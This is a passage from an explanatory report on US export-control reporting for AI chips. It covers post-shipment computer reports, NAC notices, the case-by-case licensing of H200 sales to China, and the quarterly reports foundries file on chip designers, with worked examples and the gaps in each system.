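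The section covers exports but not reexports, so a Taiwanese company shipping the same servers from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would not have to report them. BIS's 2004 guidance on post-shipment reports, by contrast, referred to "exports or reexports" under license. The current section also covers parts that an exporter sends to upgrade a computer already in a Tier 3 country, if the performance is high enough. Loose chips sent to a server factory do not clearly count as a computer or an upgrade to one.

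### Adjusted Peak Performance

Whether the servers in Abu Dhabi need a report depends on a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which BIS adopted in 2006 in place of MTOPS. The formula adds up the processors in a computer:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + ... + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the number of additions and multiplications a processor can perform per second, in trillions, on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight of 0.9 for "vector processors", which work on long rows of numbers at once and meet a technical definition in the EAR, and 0.3 for all others. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). An exporter has to report a computer if its APP is above the level in classification 4A003.b, which was 70 WT in 2025.

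Nvidia lists a peak 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second for the faster H100. With the lower weight, eight of them give:

8 × 67 × 0.3 = 160.8 WT

That is more than twice the threshold of 70 WT, so the company in Fremont must send BIS a report on the 20 servers. The exporter doesn't need to determine which kind of processor an H100 is, because the higher weight would give 482.4 WT. Even Nvidia's lower 64-bit figure of 34 trillion, which leaves out the chip's specialized matrix circuits, gives 81.6 WT with the lower weight.

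It would probably not owe one for a newer and more powerful AI server. The formula ignores calculations on shorter numbers, which scientists simulating weather or nuclear explosions often find too imprecise but which are enough for most AI work. Nvidia has therefore given some recent AI chips very little 64-bit capacity. Its B300 has more than twice the TPP of the H100, but eight B300s together manage only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second:

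10 × 0.9 = 9 WT

The server's ordinary processors add a little, but the total stays far below 70 WT. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic counts as zero. An exporter can't add up separate servers linked by an ordinary network, so a data center with 10,000 B300s would still consist of computers below the threshold.

| Server with eight chips | TPP per chip | APP of the eight chips | Report due for Abu Dhabi? |
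|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 161 to 482 WT | Yes |
| B300 | At least 36,000 | 3 to 9 WT | No |

The list of countries is also out of date for this purpose. Tier 3 includes China and several Gulf states, but none of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026, which include Malaysia. So the exporter would not have to file a report under section 743.2 for the original sale to Johor with either chip.

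BIS amended part 743 in the November 2026 rule, but neither its summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview of the main changes mentions a change to the computer reports. This section describes the wording in force in July 2026, so an exporter would need to check it against the amended part before relying on it.

### Half-yearly reports for the Wassenaar Arrangement

Exporters give much less detail in their twice-yearly Wassenaar reports under section 743.1. If the 20 servers fell under this section, the exporter would report only a classification number, the quantity (20) and the country (United Arab Emirates), so BIS could not tell from the report where to send an inspector.

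The reports are also slower. Reports on exports from January to June are due by August 1, and those on exports from July to December are due by February 1. BIS might wait seven months for a report on a January 2 shipment, compared with less than two months under section 743.2.

The reports cover only goods on the arrangement's Sensitive List that were exported under certain license exceptions or a standing authorization for an approved buyer. Exports under an individual license are exempt, as are exports to other member countries, which include India, Mexico and Turkey but not China, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

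AI chips mostly fall outside this reporting system. The United States created classifications 3A090 and 4A090 without the other Wassenaar members, so goods controlled only under those numbers are not on the Sensitive List, and exporters do not have to include them in their half-yearly reports.

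## Advance notice and license terms for chips sold to China

For some AI chips bound for China, sellers must give BIS details while it can still refuse the sale. Other reports come later: a customs declaration may reach BIS only hours before a flight leaves, and a post-shipment report arrives weeks afterward. Companies can ship certain weaker chips under the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) license exception if they give BIS 25 days' notice. They need a license for stronger chips such as Nvidia's H200, and BIS has reviewed those applications case by case since January 2026.

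The terms described here were in force before BIS's rule of November 19, 2026, which amended the parts of the EAR that contain both arrangements. Morrison Foerster's overview of the main changes mentions neither arrangement, so both probably continue, but an exporter would need to check the amended text.

### Which chips qualify for NAC

In 2023 BIS began sorting chips by "performance density" as well as TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's main circuits in square millimeters. The faster H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. The National Law Review explained that without this measure, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip's power by combining a larger number of small ones.

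The 2023 revision of 3A090 set these limits for data center chips:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph "a" | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Paragraph "a" | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Paragraph "b" | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Paragraph "b" | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A company can use NAC for the data center chips in paragraph "b" and for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not designed or marketed for data centers, mainly powerful graphics cards for games and design work. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* called the eligible products "gray-zone" chips. In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, BIS official Eileen Albanese (2023) wrote that the notices would let BIS and other agencies evaluate the national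 security risk of chips in this range.

Nvidia soon had a chip for China, the H20, that needed no notice. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 minimum for most paragraph "b" chips, and its density of about 2.9 is too low to meet the paragraph's other criteria. Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s to Chinese companies before the US government told it in April 2025 that the chip required a license. During that time, BIS received no information through NAC about one of the most important AI chips on the Chinese market.

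### What goes into a notice

An exporter gives notice on the same electronic form that companies use to apply for a license. The exporter names the parties and states the intended use, quantity and price. Under BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the exporter must add the chip's TPP and performance density, and a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. BIS uses the document to check whether a "gaming" chip is really a data center product.

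A notice can name only one ultimate consignee and one end user, according to BIS's *License exceptions*. A distributor cannot be a party to the notice. BIS therefore learns who is supposed to use the chips, which a customs declaration often doesn't show. A notice can cover up to six items, though BIS recommends one model per notice. The exporter needs a written purchase order before it ships, except for commercial samples.

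These conditions are much easier to meet for a sale to one data center than for sales through shops. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300 and could qualify for NAC on performance. But Nvidia would have struggled to name one end user for cards that thousands of people would buy from retailers. It instead released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, whose TPP is just below 4,800 and which therefore needed neither a license nor a notice.

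### The 25-day review

BIS has 25 calendar days after it registers a notice to tell the exporter that the sale needs a license. If BIS hasn't contacted the exporter by then, the exporter gets an answer on the 25th day through STELA, the automated system that also handled the 1998 computer notices. STELA either confirms that the exporter can use NAC and issues the number for the customs filing, or shows that the exporter must apply for a license. The exporter needs that number to complete the filing, so it can't treat silence from BIS as permission.

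A chip can have the right TPP and density and still fail the review. According to the commentary on JD Supra, BIS considers the item, quantity, end user and end use, so it had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips. BIS could approve a hospital's order for 200 chips but reject an unknown company's order for 20,000 of the same chips.

The 25-day period can run longer because it pauses during a multi-day failure of the filing system, a catastrophic event that affects government services, or a lapse in federal funding, such as the 43-day shutdown in October and November 2025. Even without a pause, the agencies have more time than the 10 days they had for computer sales in 1998.

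GAO could evaluate the 1998 procedure because it had the total numbers of notices and objections. Outsiders can't evaluate NAC this way because BIS handles the notices through its licensing system, and federal law normally keeps export license information confidential.

### One notice for many shipments

Suppose a California company notifies BIS that it plans to sell 5,000 chips, worth $20 million, to a hospital group in Shanghai. If BIS confirms the notice, the company can ship 500 chips in March and 1,200 in June without notifying BIS again. It can keep shipping until it reaches 5,000 chips or $20 million, as long as the end user and the chips stay the same.

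The totals can be estimates of future sales, so the figure of 5,000 might be only an optimistic guess. The company needs a purchase order for each shipment, but the orders don't have to add up to the total in the notice.

If the chips ship from California, the company enters the confirmation number in each customs filing, and BIS can use the filings to count how many of the 5,000 have shipped. If they ship from a warehouse in Taiwan, the company must still give notice, because NAC covers reexports as well as exports, but BIS gets no customs filings.

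### Sales that need no notice

Since BIS split the exception in April 2024, NAC has covered only the sales that require notice, which are those to Macau, to countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies that are headquartered or have an ultimate parent in any of those places. Other restrictions still rule out many of these sales, such as those to Russia. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covers sales of the same chips to other buyers in Country Groups D:1 and D:4 and doesn't require notice. The company in California would have to notify BIS before selling to the hospital group in Shanghai, but not before selling to a locally owned hospital in Abu Dhabi.

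ACA also covers transfers within China. The hospital group in Shanghai could sell its chips to another Chinese company without notifying BIS, as long as there was a written purchase order and no other rule, such as the one on military users, required a license for the new buyer or use. The notice would still name the hospital group as the end user. To find out about the second sale, BIS would need to obtain the purchase order or visit the site, and both are difficult in China.

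### Case-by-case licenses for the H200

NAC excludes data center chips as powerful as the H200. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell them to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). On January 15, 2026, BIS switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

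Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip and its memory. It can limit how fast an AI model runs, because the chip has to wait when data arrives too slowly. The H200 has the same TPP as the faster version of the H100 but more memory bandwidth, so BIS could not have distinguished the two by TPP alone.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
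| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | At least 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The MI325X, a rival chip from the US company AMD, has a TPP less than 1 percent below the limit. BIS named it and the H200 as examples of eligible chips.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from another country and for chips shipped to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Johor, Malaysia.

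BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter could easily spend longer than that just collecting the information on remote users.

### The cap at half of US sales

An applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Export declarations don't contain this figure because it covers domestic sales. BIS needs it to apply a cap under which the total TPP of the chips going to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP shipped to US customers.

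If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers, for example, the calculation would be:

1,000,000 × 15,832 × 0.5 = about 7.9 billion TPP

That equals 500,000 H200s. For a single model, a cap in TPP is equivalent to a cap on the number of chips. The cap rises as US sales grow, so the exporter could apply to ship more chips later. A chip made only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, would have no US sales and could not qualify.

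The applicant must also show that the exports won't delay any US orders, and that foundries won't make chips for China with capacity they would otherwise use for American customers. BIS can compare these statements with a company's order books, but would find it harder to establish what a foundry in Taiwan would have made instead.

### Who will use the chips remotely

Besides giving the buyer's name and address in the application, the exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer will screen its own customers and describe the site's physical security. It must also confirm that the chips aren't for military or military-intelligence use and that certain restricted parties won't get remote access to them.

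If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela, and those whose ultimate parent company is in one of these places. The exporter must also verify that the buyer won't transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it.

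A list of tenants would give BIS information it lacks for most data centers. But the exporter has to get the list from the buyer or another party to the sale, usually before the data center has the chips. A cloud company can sign up new customers every day, so the list can quickly go out of date. The published conditions set no schedule for updating it, although BIS can add reporting conditions to an individual license.

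### Testing in the United States

An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and may not own a stake in any company involved in the sale. It can test a sample that it chooses from a batch rather than every chip. The exporter then submits the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of its connections to other chips. These checks would expose a seller that sent a more powerful chip under the H200's name. They don't help BIS find the chips later, because the rule doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers.

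### How the route through the United States creates records

Most H200s ship from Taiwan, but under the January policy, those sold to China have to pass through the United States first. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that this route allowed the government to collect a 25 percent tariff on the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

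The detour through the United States also creates two customs filings. When the chips arrive, the importer declares their tariff code, value and country of origin to CBP. When they leave for China, the exporter files an EEI under the license, so BIS can compare the shipment with what it approved. BIS would have neither filing if the chips had flown directly from Taipei to Shanghai.

Exports of H200s in complete servers should produce a third record, the post-shipment report on high-performance computers, because the H200 has the same 64-bit speed as the H100.

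### 879,868 approved chips

The public normally sees none of this information. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of license applications. It did so under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that permits disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest. In *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

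Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) listed the approvals for these buyers, including their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
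| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These add up to 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for the remaining 308,000 or so. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS limited how many chips each manufacturer could sell to any one group of companies. ByteDance and Tencent could get twice as many by buying from both manufacturers.

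If all 300,000 AMD chips in the table were MI325Xs, the 50 percent cap would require AMD to have shipped at least 600,000 MI325Xs to US customers before it could export the full amount. AMD doesn't publish how many it has shipped to US customers, but BIS should have that number from the license applications.

Applications for the other 2.5 million chips may have been denied or withdrawn by the company, or may still be pending. BIS said it had given Congress information on both approvals and denials, but the totals reported in the press don't list denials separately.

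### How few had arrived by July

The released tables, dated May 11, 2026, marked the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Two months later, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

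The Chinese government was part of the reason, because it had been blocking imports of the H200. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case licenses. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the May records. Either BIS approved more later or the estimate was too high.

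Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power for them. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a license for "China" doesn't show whether the chips are in Hong Kong or on the mainland, or whether they are running.

Shipments increased, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May for Nvidia and AMD together. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's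 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Whether advance notice is enough

The main criticism of advance notice, that it shows only intentions, applies strongly to the H200 sales. Anyone who used the approvals to estimate China's computing power in July 2026 would have counted more than 800,000 chips that weren't in China. Such an estimate can also be too low if a buyer gets chips through smugglers, who don't apply for licenses.

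Supporters of advance notice can reply that BIS cannot stop a sale if it learns of it only after the chips have shipped. The computer inspections of the late 1990s showed how hard it is to check on goods once they are in China. BIS can also impose conditions before it grants a license, when the seller has a strong reason to accept them.

How well these requirements work depends on the license review. Inquisitr reported that, according to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". If every application has the same rating, officials can't use it to decide which buyers to investigate.

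Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern if BIS had approved sales to them, which left open whether it had. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* appears to be about the same pair. An applicant or an official could easily have visited the offices before any chips left the United States.

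Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD together account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious national security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

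Nvidia said that the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS said that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS seemed to have approved only about one chip in four. That suggests BIS was limiting the volume of sales, but it doesn't show how carefully officials checked the buyers they approved.

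## Quarterly reports from chip foundries

BIS receives a license application or an export notice only if the seller recognizes that a chip is controlled. The foundry that makes the chip may not know whether it is controlled, because it works from another company's design. Until 2025, foundries such as TSMC relied heavily on designers to tell them how powerful the finished chip would be. In January 2025, after chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese design firm turned up in a Huawei product, BIS began to presume that almost every advanced chip from a foundry was a controlled data center chip. It also required foundries to report every quarter on some of the designers they work for.

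### TSMC's chips in a Huawei product

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, also sells AI chips under the name Ascend. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so companies need a license to supply it with US-controlled goods. Since 2020, the restrictions have also covered chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese firm with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

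Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim of RAND put the number at almost 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million of those chips. Both totals are estimates rather than figures from TSMC's production records.

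None of the reports that BIS received at the time would have shown the dies going to Huawei. TSMC made them in Taiwan, so nobody filed a US customs declaration. Foundries also didn't need a license to make chips below the performance limits for a Chinese designer. A private laboratory discovered the dies after Huawei had built them into a product.

Even a simple count of dies might have raised questions. If TSMC made 2 million over two years, for example, it would have averaged 250,000 a quarter for a fairly obscure customer.

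### Why foundries could not rely on designers

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to investigate any product with more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory common in AI chips. By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits. Foundries had no guidance on whether to believe a designer's figures for chips below that threshold.

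Packaging made it harder for a foundry to judge how powerful the final product would be. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then hire another company to package it into a larger and more powerful product. Contracts could also forbid a foundry from analyzing the customer's confidential design file, and BIS acknowledged that judging a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway.

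BIS therefore turned to two facts that companies can check without trusting the designer. The foundry always knows the "node", or generation of manufacturing technology, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager.

Collecting information from foundries is also practical because only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, while any number of resellers can handle them.

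### When BIS presumes that a chip is controlled

The presumption covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with transistors that are not flat, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Smaller numbers generally mean newer technology. TSMC makes the H100 on a 4-nanometer process, but it has made 16-nanometer chips since about 2015, so the rule also covers many ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars.

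BIS presumes that such a chip belongs in paragraph "a" of 3A090 and was designed or marketed for data centers. The foundry or packager must then get a license wherever a paragraph "a" chip needs one, unless it can overcome the presumption. The January 2025 rule allowed this in the following cases:

| Who vouches for the chip | Conditions | Quarterly report to BIS? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has reviewed the company and put it on a public list | No |
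| Authorized designer | The company is based in Taiwan or certain partner countries and agrees to provide information | Yes |
| Foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and confirms a low transistor count | No |
| Approved packager | BIS has put it on a public list, and it confirms a low transistor count | No |

A company applies to BIS to become an **approved designer**, and a committee of several government agencies decides. Nvidia, AMD and Apple were on the original list. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that BIS chose companies it considered to have a low risk of diversion. BIS made no equivalent list of approved foundries.

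A company can be an **authorized designer** without having passed this review. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in one of two EAR groups of close US partners (A:1 and A:5), and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry the information for the quarterly report. This category let smaller and newer companies keep ordering chips before BIS had reviewed them.

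**Approved packagers** go through the same kind of review as approved designers. In November 2026 there were 24 worldwide, including Samsung Electronics and five other Korean companies, according to the Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

The basic limit for a "low" transistor count is 30 billion per finished package. Companies estimate the count from the size of each die and the density of the manufacturing process:

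transistors = density per square millimeter × die area, added up for all the logic dies in the package

TSMC's first 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter. A die of 300 square millimeters would therefore count as:

300 × 91 million = 27.3 billion

A single die with 27.3 billion transistors is below the limit, but two in one package total 54.6 billion, well above it. A designer could hide a powerful chip from the foundry by splitting it into two smaller dies, but the packager would see both. BIS therefore wants either the foundry or a packager that BIS trusts to confirm the final transistor count.

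A chip that overcomes the presumption is still subject to the usual license requirements if its TPP and performance density reach the thresholds in 3A090.

### What a foundry reports about its customers

As it stood in December 2025, section 743.9 of the EAR required the foundry's quarterly report to include the foundry's name and address; the name, address and contact person of each authorized designer; and a completed vetting form. For each type of chip, the foundry also had to give the designer, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold to the designer that quarter.

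The reporting quarters end on January 31, April 30, July 31 and October 31, and the foundry has 30 days after each to send its report. BIS therefore learns of a sale between one and four months after it happens. The first report covered January 15 to April 30, 2025 and was due on May 31.

The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" is always a warning sign that the foundry must explain. Seven questions concern whether the designer is a genuine business, such as whether it has no website, whether its email address lacks the company's domain name, and whether public records contradict its description of itself. A front company could avoid several "yes" answers by spending a small sum on a website and a local phone number.

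Other questions would be harder to get around. The foundry must check the designer's name, address and senior managers against the US government's combined list of restricted parties. It must also find out whether any company in the designer's corporate family has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. On the same form, the foundry reports whether the order is too large for a company of the designer's size, whether the designer is paying more than the market price, and whether money is coming from a third country with no apparent role in the sale.

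On the form, the foundry reports whether the designer has refused to answer questions about end users and end uses. If the designer names a buyer, the foundry answers "no", and the form has no space for the buyer's name. The foundry might have a detailed list of the designer's customers in its files while BIS receives only the "no".

BIS also left some doubt about which chips foundries must count. The section applies to chips that are in paragraph "a" or presumed to be, but the quantity entry refers only to chips "classified" there. If a foundry accepts an authorized designer's statement that a chip is below the limits, it could argue that it has no quantity to report. The report would then omit the chips whose classification might be false.

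Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, a deliberate exemption that creates the biggest omission in their reports. TSMC, for example, doesn't have to report any Nvidia H100s. Because the largest designers are on the approved list, the reports leave out most of the world's AI chips. BIS has good grounds to trust Nvidia's description of an H100, but a distributor can still divert the chip after Nvidia sells it.

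### A new designer orders 20,000 chips

Suppose a two-year-old company in Munich has designed an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the faster version of the H100. The company counts as an authorized designer, even though it isn't on the approved list, because it is headquartered in Germany and agrees to provide the required information. It orders 20,000 chips from TSMC, which sells it 12,000 in June 2026 and 8,000 in September.

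TSMC's report for the quarter from May to July would be due on August 30. Its main entries might look like this:

| Required information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC, address in Hsinchu, Taiwan |
| Authorized designer | Company name, address in Munich, name of a contact |
| Vetting form | 20 "no" answers, and one "yes" because the order is large for a company with 40 employees |
| Explanation of the "yes" | The company has raised money from investors and has orders from data centers |
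| Product | Name that the designer uses for the chip |
| Quantity | 12,000 |

BIS would learn about the other 8,000 chips from the next report, due on November 30. By then the company could have been selling chips from the June batch for months.

These reports would still give BIS the name of a new company that can get AI chips made, and a person to call. BIS might not otherwise know about the company, because chips coming from Taiwan would have no US customs declaration and a sale to a German data center might not need a license. BIS could ask the company which data centers had placed the orders, and look more closely if it couldn't name any.

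The 20,000 chips have a combined TPP of 160 million, about as much as 10,100 H100s, but BIS could not tell this from the report. The report has no entry for TPP, and a new company may not have published a data sheet. The reported quantity may also be too high. If TSMC sold the dies before packaging and one in ten later failed its tests, the company would end up with 18,000 working chips.

The report also doesn't reliably show where the chips are. The Munich address is the designer's office, and the dies may have gone straight from TSMC to a packager elsewhere in Taiwan. The report doesn't list the packager, the server maker or the buyer. Its entries would be the same whether the company sold all 20,000 chips to a data center in Frankfurt or half of them to a reseller in Dubai.

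The sale to Dubai would need a license, so an honest designer would apply to BIS and name the reseller. If the designer didn't apply, the next quarterly report would not reveal the sale, because it would cover only TSMC's sales to the designer since the previous report. BIS would have to ask the designer for its sales records and compare them with TSMC's total, which would make it easier to tell whether the designer had left any chips out.

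### What happened when BIS stopped enforcing a related rule

Foundries and designers accept the vetting because it can save them from needing a license. This incentive was strong in January 2025, because BIS had just published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send paragraph "a" chips almost anywhere. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS could still presume that a foundry's chips were controlled, but exporting a controlled chip to many countries no longer required a license.

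Critics said Huawei or another Chinese company could repeat the Sophgo purchases through a front company outside China. The foundry would need a license if it knew the buyer had a Chinese parent, but a front company would hide this. The Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS in June 2026 to address custom chip orders from such companies. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticized the H200 approvals, said BIS's recent guidance on Chinese-owned buyers did not solve the problem of foundry orders.

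In a July letter summarized in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had removed the license requirement that made the foundry rule effective, and demanded the agency's records under the Export Control Reform Act. In a letter quoted in August in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity" about whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to designers outside China without the checks.

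The legal argument is persuasive, but there is little public evidence that anyone used this route. Warren cited reporting that unknown quantities of powerful chips might be reaching China this way.

The same gap weakened the quarterly reports. A designer counts as "authorized" only if it agrees to provide information. A designer had less reason to agree if the foundry could supply it without a license, and section 743.9 did not require the foundry to report on designers that had not agreed. A foundry could therefore send BIS fewer reports without breaking the reporting rule.

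The number of reports BIS has received is not public, and neither is any case in which a report led to an investigation. The law that keeps license records confidential generally covers these reports too. Congress could obtain the reports and publish them, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee did with records of the H200 licenses. Even quarterly totals of designers and chips would help outsiders judge whether the system works.

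### More time for authorized designers

BIS always intended authorized status to be temporary. Under the original rule, starting April 13, 2026, a designer would have to apply for approved status and would count as authorized for only 180 days while BIS considered the application. Less than a week before that date, BIS postponed it to December 31, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that designers needed more time to apply and the bureau needed more time to process applications.

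BIS expected the extension to result in 20 more approved designers. The quarterly reports stop covering a designer once BIS approves it. If BIS rejects an application or the 180 days run out, the foundry has to rely on a transistor count or get a license. Once the later date takes effect, the reports should mostly cover designers that are waiting for a decision.

This makes sense if the purpose is to watch new customers until BIS has checked them, but it works less well for counting chips. If BIS approved the company in Munich in 2027 and the company's next order was for 200,000 chips, TSMC would not have to report any of them.

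### Narrower options since November 2026

The rule of November 19, 2026 restored the license requirement for some of the countries where a front company might operate, and made the presumption harder to overcome there. It affects designers located in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or in one of the five countries that BIS added, such as Singapore, and designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. 이 reported that foundries can no longer use a transistor count for these designers, whether they package the chips themselves or send them to an approved packager. The foundry needs a license unless the designer is approved or authorized.

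A design firm based in Singapore cannot become authorized, because Singapore is not an eligible country. It can apply for approval, or its foundry can apply for a license each time. Either way, BIS can examine the company before it receives chips. Under the old rule, the foundry could have supplied the firm by relying on a packager's count, without sending a quarterly report.

According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the limit. BIS said it would give the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. A front company in Munich would be harder to stop, because BIS formally repealed the worldwide license requirement in the same rule, so the foundry would have to discover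 that the company had a Chinese owner.

The main difficulty for chip companies is that the rule covers many harmless products. The XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes for the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 19 billion transistors. Until November 19, it was enough for a trusted packager to confirm that the chip was below the limit of 30 billion. TSMC now needs a license unless BIS approves Xiaomi as a designer.

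Three days after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had reportedly held back deliveries and that the controls threatened supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. 이 described concern in Korea about lost business for Samsung's foundry and independent packagers. Smaller design firms without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count options.

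In its annual report of April 2025, TSMC warned investors that its position in the supply chain limited its knowledge of who would ultimately use the chips it made. BIS had already accepted part of this argument in January 2025, when it chose checks based on manufacturing data and made exceptions for what it called a "substantial number of low-risk transactions". The November rule removes some of those exceptions. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send BIS their comments, according to Morrison Foerster.

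## The AI Diffusion Rule's plan to count chips worldwide

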